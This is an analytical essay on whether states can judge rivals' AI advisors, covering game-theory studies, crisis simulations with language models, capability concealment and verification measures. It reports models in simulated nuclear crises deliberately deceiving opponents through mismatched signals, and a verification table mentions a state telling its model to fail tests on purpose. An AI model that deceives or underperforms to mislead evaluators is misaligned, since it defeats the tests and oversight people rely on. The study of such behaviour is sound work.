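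Without results to go by, A's advisor would have to judge B's decisions on their merits. A beginner may mistake a grandmaster's queen sacrifice for a blunder. Even a brilliant judge may be unable to tell from a decision whether careful reasoning lay behind it. *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* (Zhang and Sarkar, 2026) shows this for a negotiation in which two sides divide a set of items. Suppose the items are ten islands. A negotiator who gives no thought to the other side demands six. One who expects that demand asks for the remaining four. One who expects a request for four asks for six, the same as the negotiator who gave the other side no thought.

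AI can be good at judging how deeply an opponent is reasoning when the opponent's moves reveal it. In *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* (Sohail, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), people and language models played rock-paper-scissors against programs that reasoned zero, one or two steps ahead, for 40 rounds per program. The researchers inferred each player's beliefs about its opponent from the player's moves. OpenAI's GPT-5 identified the program's depth more accurately than people did at every level. Its scores improved as the programs became more sophisticated, while people's fell slightly. But each program kept to one depth throughout a block of rounds and made no moves to appear simpler than it was.

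Zhang and Sarkar found much less consistent results when they gave four models 30 of an opponent's past moves and checked whether each model chose the right reply. Success varied widely between games, even when the moves contained little randomness.

| Game | Right replies, across the four models |
|---|---|
| Requesting money, with a bonus for slightly undercutting the opponent | 81% to 91% |
| A five-player version of the same idea | 55% to 66% |
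| An auction in which losers also pay | 10% to 18% |
| Two players making demands on a fixed sum | 0.5% to 2.5% |

The game closest to bargaining between states gave the worst results. These scores combine two skills, recognising how deeply the opponent reasons and choosing a reply. Against the deepest reasoners, the models identified the opponent's depth almost exactly, but in 64 of 80 trials they then chose the move of a player who had not considered the opponent. Stronger models may do better. Still, A is unlikely to see as many as 30 comparable moves from B in a generation of crises.

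### The King's College London simulations

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) comes closest to testing whether a state's own AI could judge a rival's in an international crisis. Payne, of King's College London, had three language models play the leaders of two nuclear-armed states in 21 games totalling 329 turns. Each pair of models met six times, and each model also played one game against a copy of itself.

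On every turn, a model first assessed its opponent, including how well the opponent predicted its own moves. It then forecast the opponent's next action before choosing a public signal and an action, which could differ. Both sides moved at the same time, choosing from 30 options that ran from complete surrender to strategic nuclear war. Payne gave each option a hidden value between −95 and 1,000 to measure how far the forecasts missed.

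| Model | Wins without a deadline | Wins with a deadline | Average forecast error | Tendency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 85 points | Almost none |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 | 97 points | Expected too little aggression, by 43 points |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 | 149 points | Expected too much aggression, by 55 points |

(The win counts exclude the three games between copies.) An 85-point error equals the gap between holding large military exercises and announcing that nuclear weapons are under consideration.

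The models reasoned at length about each other's beliefs and intentions, and often described their opponents well. They were worse at recognising deliberate deception. When the stakes were low, Claude's actions matched its signals 84% of the time, which built trust. At middle levels of escalation, it went beyond its signals 70% of the time. Its opponents never adapted, although they could see both its recent signals and its actions. GPT-5.2 attributed the mismatch to "poor self-calibration". Payne interprets this as projection, in which GPT-5.2, itself cautious and consistent, mistook a strategy for incompetence. A state could underrate a rival's advisors in the same way if it treated every move its own advisors would not recommend as a mistake.

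A long record could mislead too. GPT-5.2 was so restrained in games without a deadline that its opponents learned they could safely escalate against it. When a deadline meant certain defeat, it escalated suddenly. In two such games, Gemini cited GPT-5.2's habit of not carrying out its threats, and GPT-5.2 then launched a devastating nuclear attack. Both attacks were larger than GPT-5.2 had chosen because of a rule that simulated accidents. In one of these games, Gemini had 18 turns of evidence, but all of it came from before GPT-5.2's situation became desperate.

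These results only indirectly support the claim that a rival can mislead a state's own AI, because the deception was about intentions, not the quality of advice. The models also rated each other's forecasting skill every turn, but Payne reports only how accurate the forecasts were, not the ratings. The full results are online, so another researcher could check the ratings against the forecasts' accuracy and directly test whether one AI can judge another in a crisis.

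The study's most publicised result is less informative about AI advisors. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games, and no model ever chose any of the eight options for making concessions. But the rules gave territory to whichever side escalated further, and one side's gain was always the other's loss. The game therefore had no settlement that both sides would prefer to fighting, so it cannot show whether misperception would prevent one. AI Frontiers objects that no political leader would let a machine decide on nuclear war or follow its advice blindly. This objection is a good reason to doubt the headlines, but it does not affect the evidence about forecasting and deception.

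The evidence is also narrow. Three models played 21 games, and developers have since replaced all three with stronger ones. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) notes that every game was in English, whereas real rivals would often question their advisors in different languages.

### The electronic mail game

If neither state can tell how good the other's advisors are, each may also wonder what the other thinks of its advisors, and so on through a chain of beliefs about beliefs. The economist Ariel Rubinstein's electronic mail game, published in 1989, is an example in which a tiny doubt very high in such a chain changes what people do. Grafenhofer and Kuhle (2018) analyse a close variant in *Observing Each Other's Observations in the Electronic Mail Game*.

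The game can be adapted to two states with troops on a shared border. Withdrawing them is usually unsafe, but when conditions are right, each state gains 2 if both withdraw. A state that withdraws alone loses 3, and a state that stays put gets nothing. Only state 1 can see when conditions are right. When they are, its computer automatically sends state 2 a message, state 2's computer confirms it, state 1's computer confirms the confirmation, and so on. Each message has a 1% chance of getting lost, and the exchange ends when one does. Each state then decides separately whether to withdraw.

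- If conditions are wrong, state 1 sends nothing and stays put.
- If state 2 receives nothing, it concludes that conditions are probably wrong, and it stays put.
- Suppose state 1 sends a message and hears nothing back. Either its message was lost (a 1% chance) or the reply was (0.99%, because the message had to arrive first). It is therefore slightly more likely, at 50.25%, that state 2 received nothing and is staying put. Withdrawing would cost state 1 about 0.5 on average, so it stays put even though it knows that conditions are right.
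- Suppose state 2 receives the message, confirms it and hears nothing more. By the same reasoning its confirmation was probably the message that got lost, in which case state 1 is staying put. So state 2 stays put too.

The last step can be repeated for any number of messages. Even after 20 have arrived, when both states know that conditions are right, know that the other knows, and so on for many levels, neither withdraws. If each state had an AI advisor that correctly identified an opportunity for peace, a small doubt about what the other's advisor had concluded could likewise keep both states from acting on it.

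In Grafenhofer and Kuhle's model, each player also gets a direct but imperfect look at what the other has received, like a general who sees from a distance that somebody has entered the other general's camp. If this second source is accurate enough, the players can coordinate, although it remains possible that both always play safe. For states, the second source might be a spy who reports what B's leaders have been told. Rubinstein noted that coordination may also become possible again if the number of messages is limited.

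### How many steps people take

People seldom reason far enough to encounter Rubinstein's problem. In a guessing game that Rosemarie Nagel studied in 1995, each player picks a number from 0 to 100, and the player closest to two thirds of the average wins. Someone who expects the others to guess at random expects an average of 50 and picks 33. Someone who expects everyone else to pick 33 picks 22. Repeating this reasoning without end leads to 0. Teo (2026) reports in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* that first guesses in the original study clustered near 37, which suggests only one or two steps of reasoning. Zhang and Sarkar report that people reach at most about four steps in experiments designed to measure depth of reasoning.

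In *The Curse of Shared Knowledge*, Bolander, Engelhardt and Nicolet (2020) ran three experiments with 802 people and found that participants had great difficulty accepting that no number of levels of "I know that you know" adds up to common knowledge. Leaders who reason like these participants would probably withdraw their troops after a few confirmations. This mistake can help people cooperate when perfect logicians would not, but it also makes them act together when they should not rely on each other.

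The danger in Chadefaux's model remains, because a bluffing state only has to misjudge whether its rival knows the truth, which takes one or two steps of reasoning about what the other side knows. The objection therefore does not need the electronic mail game and is more convincing without it.

AI advisors could bring some of the deeper doubts back. When Zhang and Sarkar told their four models how deeply an opponent reasoned, the models' replies were within one step of correct in more than 80% of trials in every game, at depths of up to ten steps. Such an advisor could warn leaders about doubts no staff officer would have thought of. But deeper reasoning is not always better. If the average guess in Nagel's game is 37, the winning guess is about 25. Teo cites an earlier comparison in which leading models guessed around 18, too low to win against such players. A perfect logician's guess of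 0 would do much worse. An advisor that assumes B's leaders reason as deeply as it does will misread them, however well it understands B's AI.

### Two states with nearly the same model

If states A and B used nearly the same model, much of A's doubt about B's model would disappear, because A could describe a crisis to its own copy from B's side and see what the copy recommends. The states could end up with such similar models because anyone can download the best Chinese models, or because distillation has made rivals' models alike.

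A would still not know which secret files B's copy can read, who edits its reports or whether B's leaders believe them. If the model, the data, the organisation and the leaders contributed equally and independently to A's uncertainty, removing all doubt about the model would reduce the standard deviation of A's estimate by only 13%. If the model accounted for half the variance, the reduction would be 29%.

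Two copies of the same model can also fail to predict each other. In Payne's game between two copies of Claude, one side was close to defeat by turn 5. On turn 7 it threatened a strategic nuclear strike while its opponent chose a much milder threat, and it went on to win. The copies had the same abilities but different roles and briefings. GPT-5.2's game against itself lasted 40 turns without a decisive result. These were single games in different scenarios, so they show only that sharing a model doesn't guarantee accurate prediction.

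Copies of the same model would tend to make the same mistakes, but whether this prevents a deal depends on the mistake. Suppose A's true chance of winning is 0.6 and war would inflict losses of 0.1 on each side. If the model overrates attackers, and A would be the attacker, both governments might get an estimate of 0.75 for A's chance. Both would be wrong, but they would agree, so they could still make a deal. If the model instead adds 0.15 to its user's own chance, A would get an estimate of 0.75 for A's chance and B would get 0.45. The gap of 0.3 is larger than the combined losses of 0.2, so no deal is possible. A sycophantic model would therefore be especially dangerous if both sides used it.

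Sharing a model would also make it easier for the two states to deceive each other. A could rehearse a bluff against its own copy until it found a version that the copy rated as credible. B could do the same to A, and each would know that the other could. Neither could then be sure whether its advisor was confident because the evidence was good or because the rival had rehearsed.

### How large the remaining error is

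An error about B's advisors can matter in two ways, one of which requires the quality of advice to have a much larger effect than the other. The error can leave no deal that both sides prefer to war, but only if the quality of advice substantially changes the odds of winning. Suppose the best advisors add 10 percentage points to a state's chance of winning compared with the worst. If A and B both have the best advisors and each believes the other has the worst, their estimates of A's chance differ by 0.2. With combined costs of 0.2, even this extreme case leaves one possible deal. If war cost each side only 0.05, errors half as large would use up the bargaining range.

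A mistaken bluff doesn't require such an effect on the odds of winning. A modest error about the chance of detection, such as estimating 0.4 when the true chance is 0.6, is enough if bluffing is worthwhile at the estimated chance but not at the true one. Errors about how well B's AI detects bluffs are therefore more likely to matter than errors about how well it plans campaigns.

The error that AI advisors add also has to be compared with the error they remove. Suppose each state's estimate of the odds now has a typical error of 10 percentage points. Good advisors reduce this to 5, but doubt about the rival's advisors adds a separate error of 5. If these errors are independent, they combine as the square root of the sum of their squares, so the total is about 7 points, still 30% smaller than before. The new error would have to reach nearly 9 points to cancel the improvement.

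Some of that error would exist without AI, because states have always had to guess how good their rivals' human analysts were, as Russia did with Japan's in 1904. AI would make the problem worse only if the quality of its advice varied more between states, or changed faster, than the quality of human advice. It may well change faster, because a government can replace its model overnight but needs years to train a new generation of analysts.

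## Whether concealment, demonstration or inspection changes the risk

A state with excellent AI advisors has to decide whether to let its rival know. A rival that believes the advisors are excellent may concede more or give up a planned attack. It may also make their advice worse by changing its codes or planting false information.

### When states reveal a secret capability

Some military capabilities, unlike tanks, depend on the enemy not knowing about them. In the 1960s the United States was very good at tracking Soviet missile submarines but kept this secret, because the Soviets could have responded by making the submarines quieter. A spy ring eventually told Moscow, and Green and Long (2017) write in *Invisible Doomsday Machines* that the Americans needed years to recover part of the ability. Secrecy also meant that the capability could not deter the Soviets while they did not know about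 it.

Green and Long suggest that before revealing a capability, a government ask whether it is unique and how easily the adversary could counter it. According to East German intelligence sources, the United States developed a programme called CANOPY WING in the early 1980s to disrupt Soviet military command systems. The Soviets could probably have fixed the weakness fairly easily, so Washington kept the programme secret. In 1983, after Soviet forces shot down a Korean airliner, Washington revealed that it had intercepted their voice communications, to expose Soviet lies about the incident. The interception was useful but hardly unique, and the Soviet air defence forces were likely to resist an expensive overhaul of their procedures.

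Earlier research mostly held that states have little reason to reveal secret capabilities. Green and Long (2019), in *Conceal or Reveal*, argue that a long peacetime rivalry changes this, and that states are more likely to reveal a capability if it could be duplicated and the adversary may struggle to counter it. Their main evidence is a single case, Cold War submarine hunting.

By these two tests, a state has more reason to hide some parts of an AI advisor than others. The underlying model is seldom unique and a rival can do little to counter it, so its owner loses little by showing it off. But an ability to predict a rival's mobilisation from its orders of railway fuel may be unique, and the rival could defeat it by ordering fuel at random. States will therefore tend to advertise their models and hide their data, which worsens the existing imbalance in what outsiders can see.

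A state can sometimes reveal what a capability does while hiding how it works. The United States apparently did this with stealth aircraft in the 1980s, when it let the Soviets learn that stealth worked but fed them misleading technical details. In 1988 the CIA still had no evidence of a Soviet system that could counter stealth. Holmes (2020), in *Article Review 145*, recommends the same approach more generally. A navy, for example, could show that it can hit ships at a certain distance without revealing the missile's technical data.

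A state can't demonstrate an AI advisor's ability the way it can test a missile, because the advisor only produces decisions that may turn out well. Without such a test, rivals have little reason to believe a state's claim that its advisor is brilliant.

Hiding an advisor can also make it less useful. Holmes notes that a weapon kept completely secret may perform badly because nobody has practised with it. Green and Long describe classified wargames in which many players lack clearance for the most secret programmes and must accept their effects on trust. One organiser called these effects "magic pixie dust". If a government shows its best AI advisor to only a dozen officials, others may ignore its advice in a crisis, so a rival that underrated the advice would be partly right.

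### Strong states that feign weakness

In autumn 1950, American leaders were deciding whether to advance through North Korea towards the Chinese border. China wanted to stop them, yet it hid most of its preparations. Its soldiers marched on mountain roads and had orders to stop moving if an aircraft appeared. In late November the American command estimated that it faced about 70,000 Chinese "volunteers", when more than 300,000 had crossed the border. The American offensive ended in disaster, but by hiding its troops China had given up its best chance of preventing the attack.

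*Feigning Weakness* (Slantchev 2010) explains why a strong state might hide its strength. During negotiations it wants its opponent to think it is strong, so that the opponent concedes more. But if the talks fail, it wants the opponent to think it is weak, so that the opponent prepares less. In Slantchev's model, state A makes a demand, and state B accepts or fights. Before fighting, B can pay to mobilise more forces, which helps most against a strong A.

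Suppose a weak A would win with probability 0.3 and a strong A with probability 0.7, and each side loses 0.1 by fighting. Mobilising costs B another 0.1 and reduces a weak A's chance to 0.25 and a strong A's to 0.5. If *q* is B's estimate of the probability that A is strong, mobilising pays when

0.2*q* + 0.05(1 − *q*) > 0.1

or when *q* is above one third. If B starts out thinking the chances are even, the model has an equilibrium in which a strong A hides its strength half the time.

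| A's type | What A demands | B's response |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 0.53 | Accepts |
| Strong, feigning weakness | 0.53 | Accepts |
| Strong, showing its strength | 0.70 | Refuses and mobilises 56% of the time |

A strong A gets 0.53 on average whichever demand it makes, because the larger demand often leads to war with a prepared opponent. In other versions of the example, where a strong A would do well even against a prepared B, B must sometimes refuse the smaller demand too. When B does so, the strong A, like China, fights an opponent that has not mobilised.

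A rival's silence is therefore weak evidence that it has nothing to hide. After hearing the modest demand, B should still see a one-in-three chance that A is strong. Similarly, a government that never mentions its AI advisors may have poor ones or be saving good ones for a war.

A state that feigns weakness also finds it harder to learn from its rival. Fey and Ramsay argue that a rational state should treat its rival's confidence as evidence. But if A has persuaded B that A is badly advised, A can learn very little from B's confidence, because A created it. Slantchev warns that war may then be the only thing that corrects either side's beliefs.

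Slantchev also finds that states feign weakness less often when their opponents need few resources to prepare, because such opponents take precautions anyway. Many precautions against a clever advisor, such as varying military routines, need few resources. If B takes them regardless of what it believes about A's advisor, A gains little by hiding the advisor's quality, though it still has reason to hide the advisor's sources.

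The model fits the Korean case well, but Slantchev acknowledges that it leaves out both countries' domestic politics and that war may have been unavoidable by November.

### The December 2026 cryptography statement

In their joint statement of 5 December about weaknesses in internet cryptography, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced a capability but withheld the algorithms, the methods and the exact dates of the discoveries. They said the weaknesses did not affect the newer US post-quantum standards, which should withstand quantum computers.

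A foreign government could still infer a good deal. The companies urged everyone to move faster to the new standards, so the flaws are probably in the older methods those standards replace. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) points out that the companies did not say whether elliptic-curve mathematics, which protects Bitcoin transactions, is affected. Because two companies had found weaknesses separately, a rival with slightly weaker models could reasonably expect to find some soon, and knowing that weaknesses exist makes the search more worthwhile. The companies acknowledged that "American labs are not the only research labs", a line Ma (2026) also highlighted in *Anthropic and OpenAI speed up plans for new security to 2027*.

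The companies' plans were more convincing than their statements. Both brought the switch to the new standards forward from several years away to the first half of 2027. This is a costly signal because it takes money and effort, but it is imperfect because a company that feared an early quantum computer might do the same.

A rival could not tell whether an attack would take an afternoon or remain impractical for years. It also could not tell whether American agencies had already used the weaknesses to read its messages, and a cautious government would have to consider that possibility. But the announcement is some evidence against a long campaign of secret reading, since it encourages everyone to replace the vulnerable systems. The Allies kept their success against Enigma secret so that Germany would not replace it.

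The partial disclosure confused even observers with no reason to suspect a trick. According to The Rupture Brief, three US agencies said on 2 December that there was no immediate and widespread threat, while a separate National Security Agency notice called the discoveries "a significant threat". *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes a week of conflicting warnings that rattled markets. Johnson took the joint statement as a strong sign that no cryptographic catastrophe was imminent (*OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, 2026).

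The companies could have offered proof, but doing so would have helped attackers. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) had named the two algorithms it attacked, a new signature scheme called HAWK and a weakened version of the widely used cipher AES. No system in use was at risk. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) explains that a full attack like the one on HAWK is very easy to verify, because anyone can run the code and see whether it recovers the keys. A modest speed-up like the one on AES is harder to check.

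Someone with a full attack could prove that it works without sharing the code, by recovering keys that a sceptic had made. Nobody can prove a model's strategic judgement this way. A rival therefore learns from the December statement that American companies have unreleased models that are very good at mathematics, but not how well those models would advise a president.

### Why disclosure can calm one race and worsen another

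Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, model what happens when rivals learn about each other's progress. Two states race to build a powerful and dangerous military technology, such as an advanced AI system. Each has a research capability *x*, which chance sets somewhere between zero and a known maximum, and each chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. Safety slows a state down, so its performance in the race is

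*k* = *x* − *s*

The state with the higher performance is more likely to win. State 1 wins with probability

1 / (1 + *e*<sup>−*m*(*k*<sub>1</sub> − *k*<sub>2</sub>)</sup>)

which has the same shape as the formula for chess ratings. The number *m* measures how decisive the race is. If *m* is 0, the winner is random. If *m* is 6, a performance lead of 0.1 gives a state a 65% chance of winning, and if *m* is very large, the better performer almost always wins.

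The winner then uses the technology, succeeding with probability *s* and otherwise causing a disaster that harms both states equally. A state gets 1 if it wins and succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *η* if its rival wins and succeeds, where *η* measures enmity. When *η* is 1, a state considers its rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Emery-Xu and colleagues compare three conditions: neither state knows even its own capability, each state knows only its own, or both capabilities are public.

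When capabilities are public, the states' choices depend on the capability gap, Δ. If the better performer always wins, the leader's safety is Δ/*η*, capped at 1, and the laggard's is (1 − *η*) times the leader's.

| Gap in capability, with enmity of 0.9 | Leader's safety | Laggard's safety | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 or more | 1 | 0.1 | None |
| 0.45 | 0.5 | 0.05 | 50% |
| 0.09 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 90% |

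In the middle row, the laggard could win by cutting its safety slightly below 0.05, but it would then succeed less than 5% of the time, so winning would be worth less than 0.05. Letting the leader win gives the laggard a 50% chance of an outcome worth 0.1, for an expected value of 0.05. The laggard therefore gains nothing by cutting further, and the leader can maintain a safety level of 0.5. When the gap is small, the leader can maintain hardly any safety, because the laggard could overtake it with a small cut.

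When capabilities are private, each state can respond only to its own. A strong state expects to be ahead, so it can be careful, while a weak one takes risks. The danger then comes from races between two weak states, neither of which knows that the other is weak.

Disclosure therefore calms states that turn out to be far apart in capability but alarms them if they are close. Which effect is larger depends on how decisive the race is. With enmity of 0.9 and a maximum capability of 1.44, public information is safer when *m* is below 6 and more dangerous above it. The difference can be small, as in the extreme case where the better performer always wins and the model's formulas give about a 50% chance of disaster under both conditions. States that do not know even their own capability are at least as safe as states that know only their own.

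The model builds on *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, who assumed that the better performer always wins. They found that public information makes a race between bitter enemies more dangerous. Emery-Xu and colleagues show that this result can reverse when luck matters more.

They illustrate the model with one historical case for each combination of gap and information.

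| | Small gap | Large gap |
|---|---|---|
| Private information | South Africa's secret nuclear weapons, which started no race | The missile gap, when America built rapidly because it thought it was behind |
| Public information | Sputnik, which America answered with its own satellite within four months | The Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which most states without nuclear weapons do not try to catch up |

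These cases show how the model works but hardly test it, because Emery-Xu and colleagues picked them as illustrations. South Africa's neighbours had little ability to build nuclear weapons, whatever they knew. The missile gap is the most relevant case for AI advisors. If the Soviet Union had credibly shown how few missiles it had, the United States might have built fewer, but Khrushchev could no longer have bluffed about Soviet strength.

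For an AI advisor, cutting safety would mean letting leaders rely on a system before anyone had tested it properly, and the disaster would be a war started on bad advice. A race for better advice is probably not very decisive, because a slightly better advisor brings a slight advantage and the loser can keep improving its own. If so, disclosure is the safer choice in the model. But states act on how decisive they think the race is, and Emery-Xu and colleagues warn that hype about rapid progress can increase the danger. Their model also leaves out bargaining, so it cannot show whether disclosure would help two states settle a dispute over territory.

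### What each remedy would reveal

Governments could work together to reduce the uncertainty, but most of the possible measures reveal something about the model, which is already the most visible part of an advisor.

| Measure | What it reveals about advisor quality | How an owner could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Counting chips | A rough limit on the model | Hide a data centre or copy someone else's model |
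| Joint tests | The model's skill at the test questions | Do badly on purpose, or enter a model its leaders do not use |
| Open weights | The model | Use a different version in private |
| Sealed forecasts | The combined value of the model and secret data | Open only the successful ones |
| Confidence-building measures | The advisor's official place in the organisation | Break the rules in a crisis |
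| Promises of restraint | Nothing, since they concern intentions | Wait, then break the promise |

Inspectors could visit data centres and count the chips, since the number of chips limits how large a model the owner could train. Showing that no other data centres exist would be harder. Patell and Guest note that ruling out secret models might require relatively invasive tracking of computing power across a whole country. Even with a perfect count, inspectors would learn little about AI advisors, because advisors need few chips to run.

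**Joint tests.** In summer 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic ran safety tests on each other's models (Bloomberg Law, *Rivals OpenAI, Anthropic Team Up for Research on AI Model Safety*, 2025). Fierce competitors can evidently cooperate this far, but the companies tested only models that were already public. Two governments could likewise give each other's models a set of questions. A high score would be good evidence that a model is capable, but a state that wanted to feign weakness could tell its model to fail.

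Publishing a model's weights gives a rival state access to the model, but the rival still cannot be sure that the other government uses the published version. Patell and Guest point out that anyone with the weights can easily remove a model's trained refusals, so inspectors would have to show that nobody had altered the model since the last check.

A state could use a hash function to seal its advisor's forecasts, then reveal them after the events. A hash function turns any document into a short string of characters, and finding a second document that gives the same string is practically impossible. The state adds some random text to the forecasts, so that nobody can guess them by trying likely ones, and gives its rival the resulting string. Later it releases the full document, and the rival checks that it produces the same string.

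This method tests the model and the secret data together without immediately exposing the data. But a state with no skill could seal 100 yes-or-no forecasts, get about 50 right and open only those. Or it could seal every possible set of answers to ten yes-or-no questions, which takes 1,024 documents, and open the one that turned out to be entirely correct. To prevent this, the two states would have to agree on the questions beforehand, allow one document each and count any unopened forecast as wrong. They would also need a great many questions, as an owner does when it grades its own advisor.

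Sealed assessments could be particularly useful for showing that a state can detect bluffs. Suppose A makes a threat, B refuses to give in and A backs down. A does not know whether B saw through the bluff or merely took a chance. If B then opens an assessment, sealed during the crisis, that gave a 90% chance that A was bluffing, A can check it against its own knowledge that it was. A also learns that B's leaders acted in line with the advice.

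One such assessment could be enough to change A's behaviour. In Chadefaux's model, with the numbers used earlier, a weak A should stop bluffing once it thinks B has more than a 50% chance of detecting the bluff. Suppose A thinks it 80% likely that B detects one bluff in three and 20% likely that B detects nine in ten. A's average estimate is 45%, so it bluffs. One proven detection raises the average to 56%, so A stops. This works only if B has agreed to open every assessment, including embarrassing ones. B might also refuse because the assessment would help A work out where B got its information.

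**Confidence-building measures** are modest agreements that help rivals avoid accidents and misunderstandings. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* lists a political declaration on responsible military AI, endorsed by sixty countries, and the November 2024 agreement between Presidents Biden and Xi that humans should control nuclear weapons. It also proposes an agreement on incidents involving autonomous systems, modelled on the Cold War agreement about incidents at sea.

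Such agreements at least indicate where a government is not supposed to use AI. Two governments could also tell each other which offices receive AI assessments and who reviews them. Neither could easily check the other's answers, and even accurate answers would not show whether a leader reads the assessments. But these talks take little effort and do not expose any sources. They could also give a government a way to explain that a strange move was a software error.

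**Promises of restraint.** Better information would not reassure a state that fears a power shift. Patell and Guest ask how the United States could promise not to use very powerful AI to threaten other countries' survival. Spending money on reassurance would not be enough to prove its good intentions, because an aggressive United States would want to avoid a preventive attack at least as much as a peaceful one would, and so would spend the money too. Leaders and their aims also change, so one president's sincere promise might not bind the next.

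A penalty for breaking the promise would make it more convincing. For example, the United States could house many of its AI chips in a country it has little control over and use them remotely. If it broke its promise, the host could seize or destroy them. Patell and Guest regard this as speculative and admit that the penalty might look trivial beside the gains from dominating the world. The gains from good advice are much smaller, so a smaller penalty might be enough. But the two sides would first have to agree on what counts as misusing an advisor, and some bans, such as one on planning a surprise attack, would be almost impossible to monitor.

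Patell and Guest also warn that some signals of restraint could backfire. If a government announced new rules for weapons derived from AI, its rivals might conclude that such weapons were coming. A promise not to exploit a much better AI advisor could reveal to a rival that the advisor exists.
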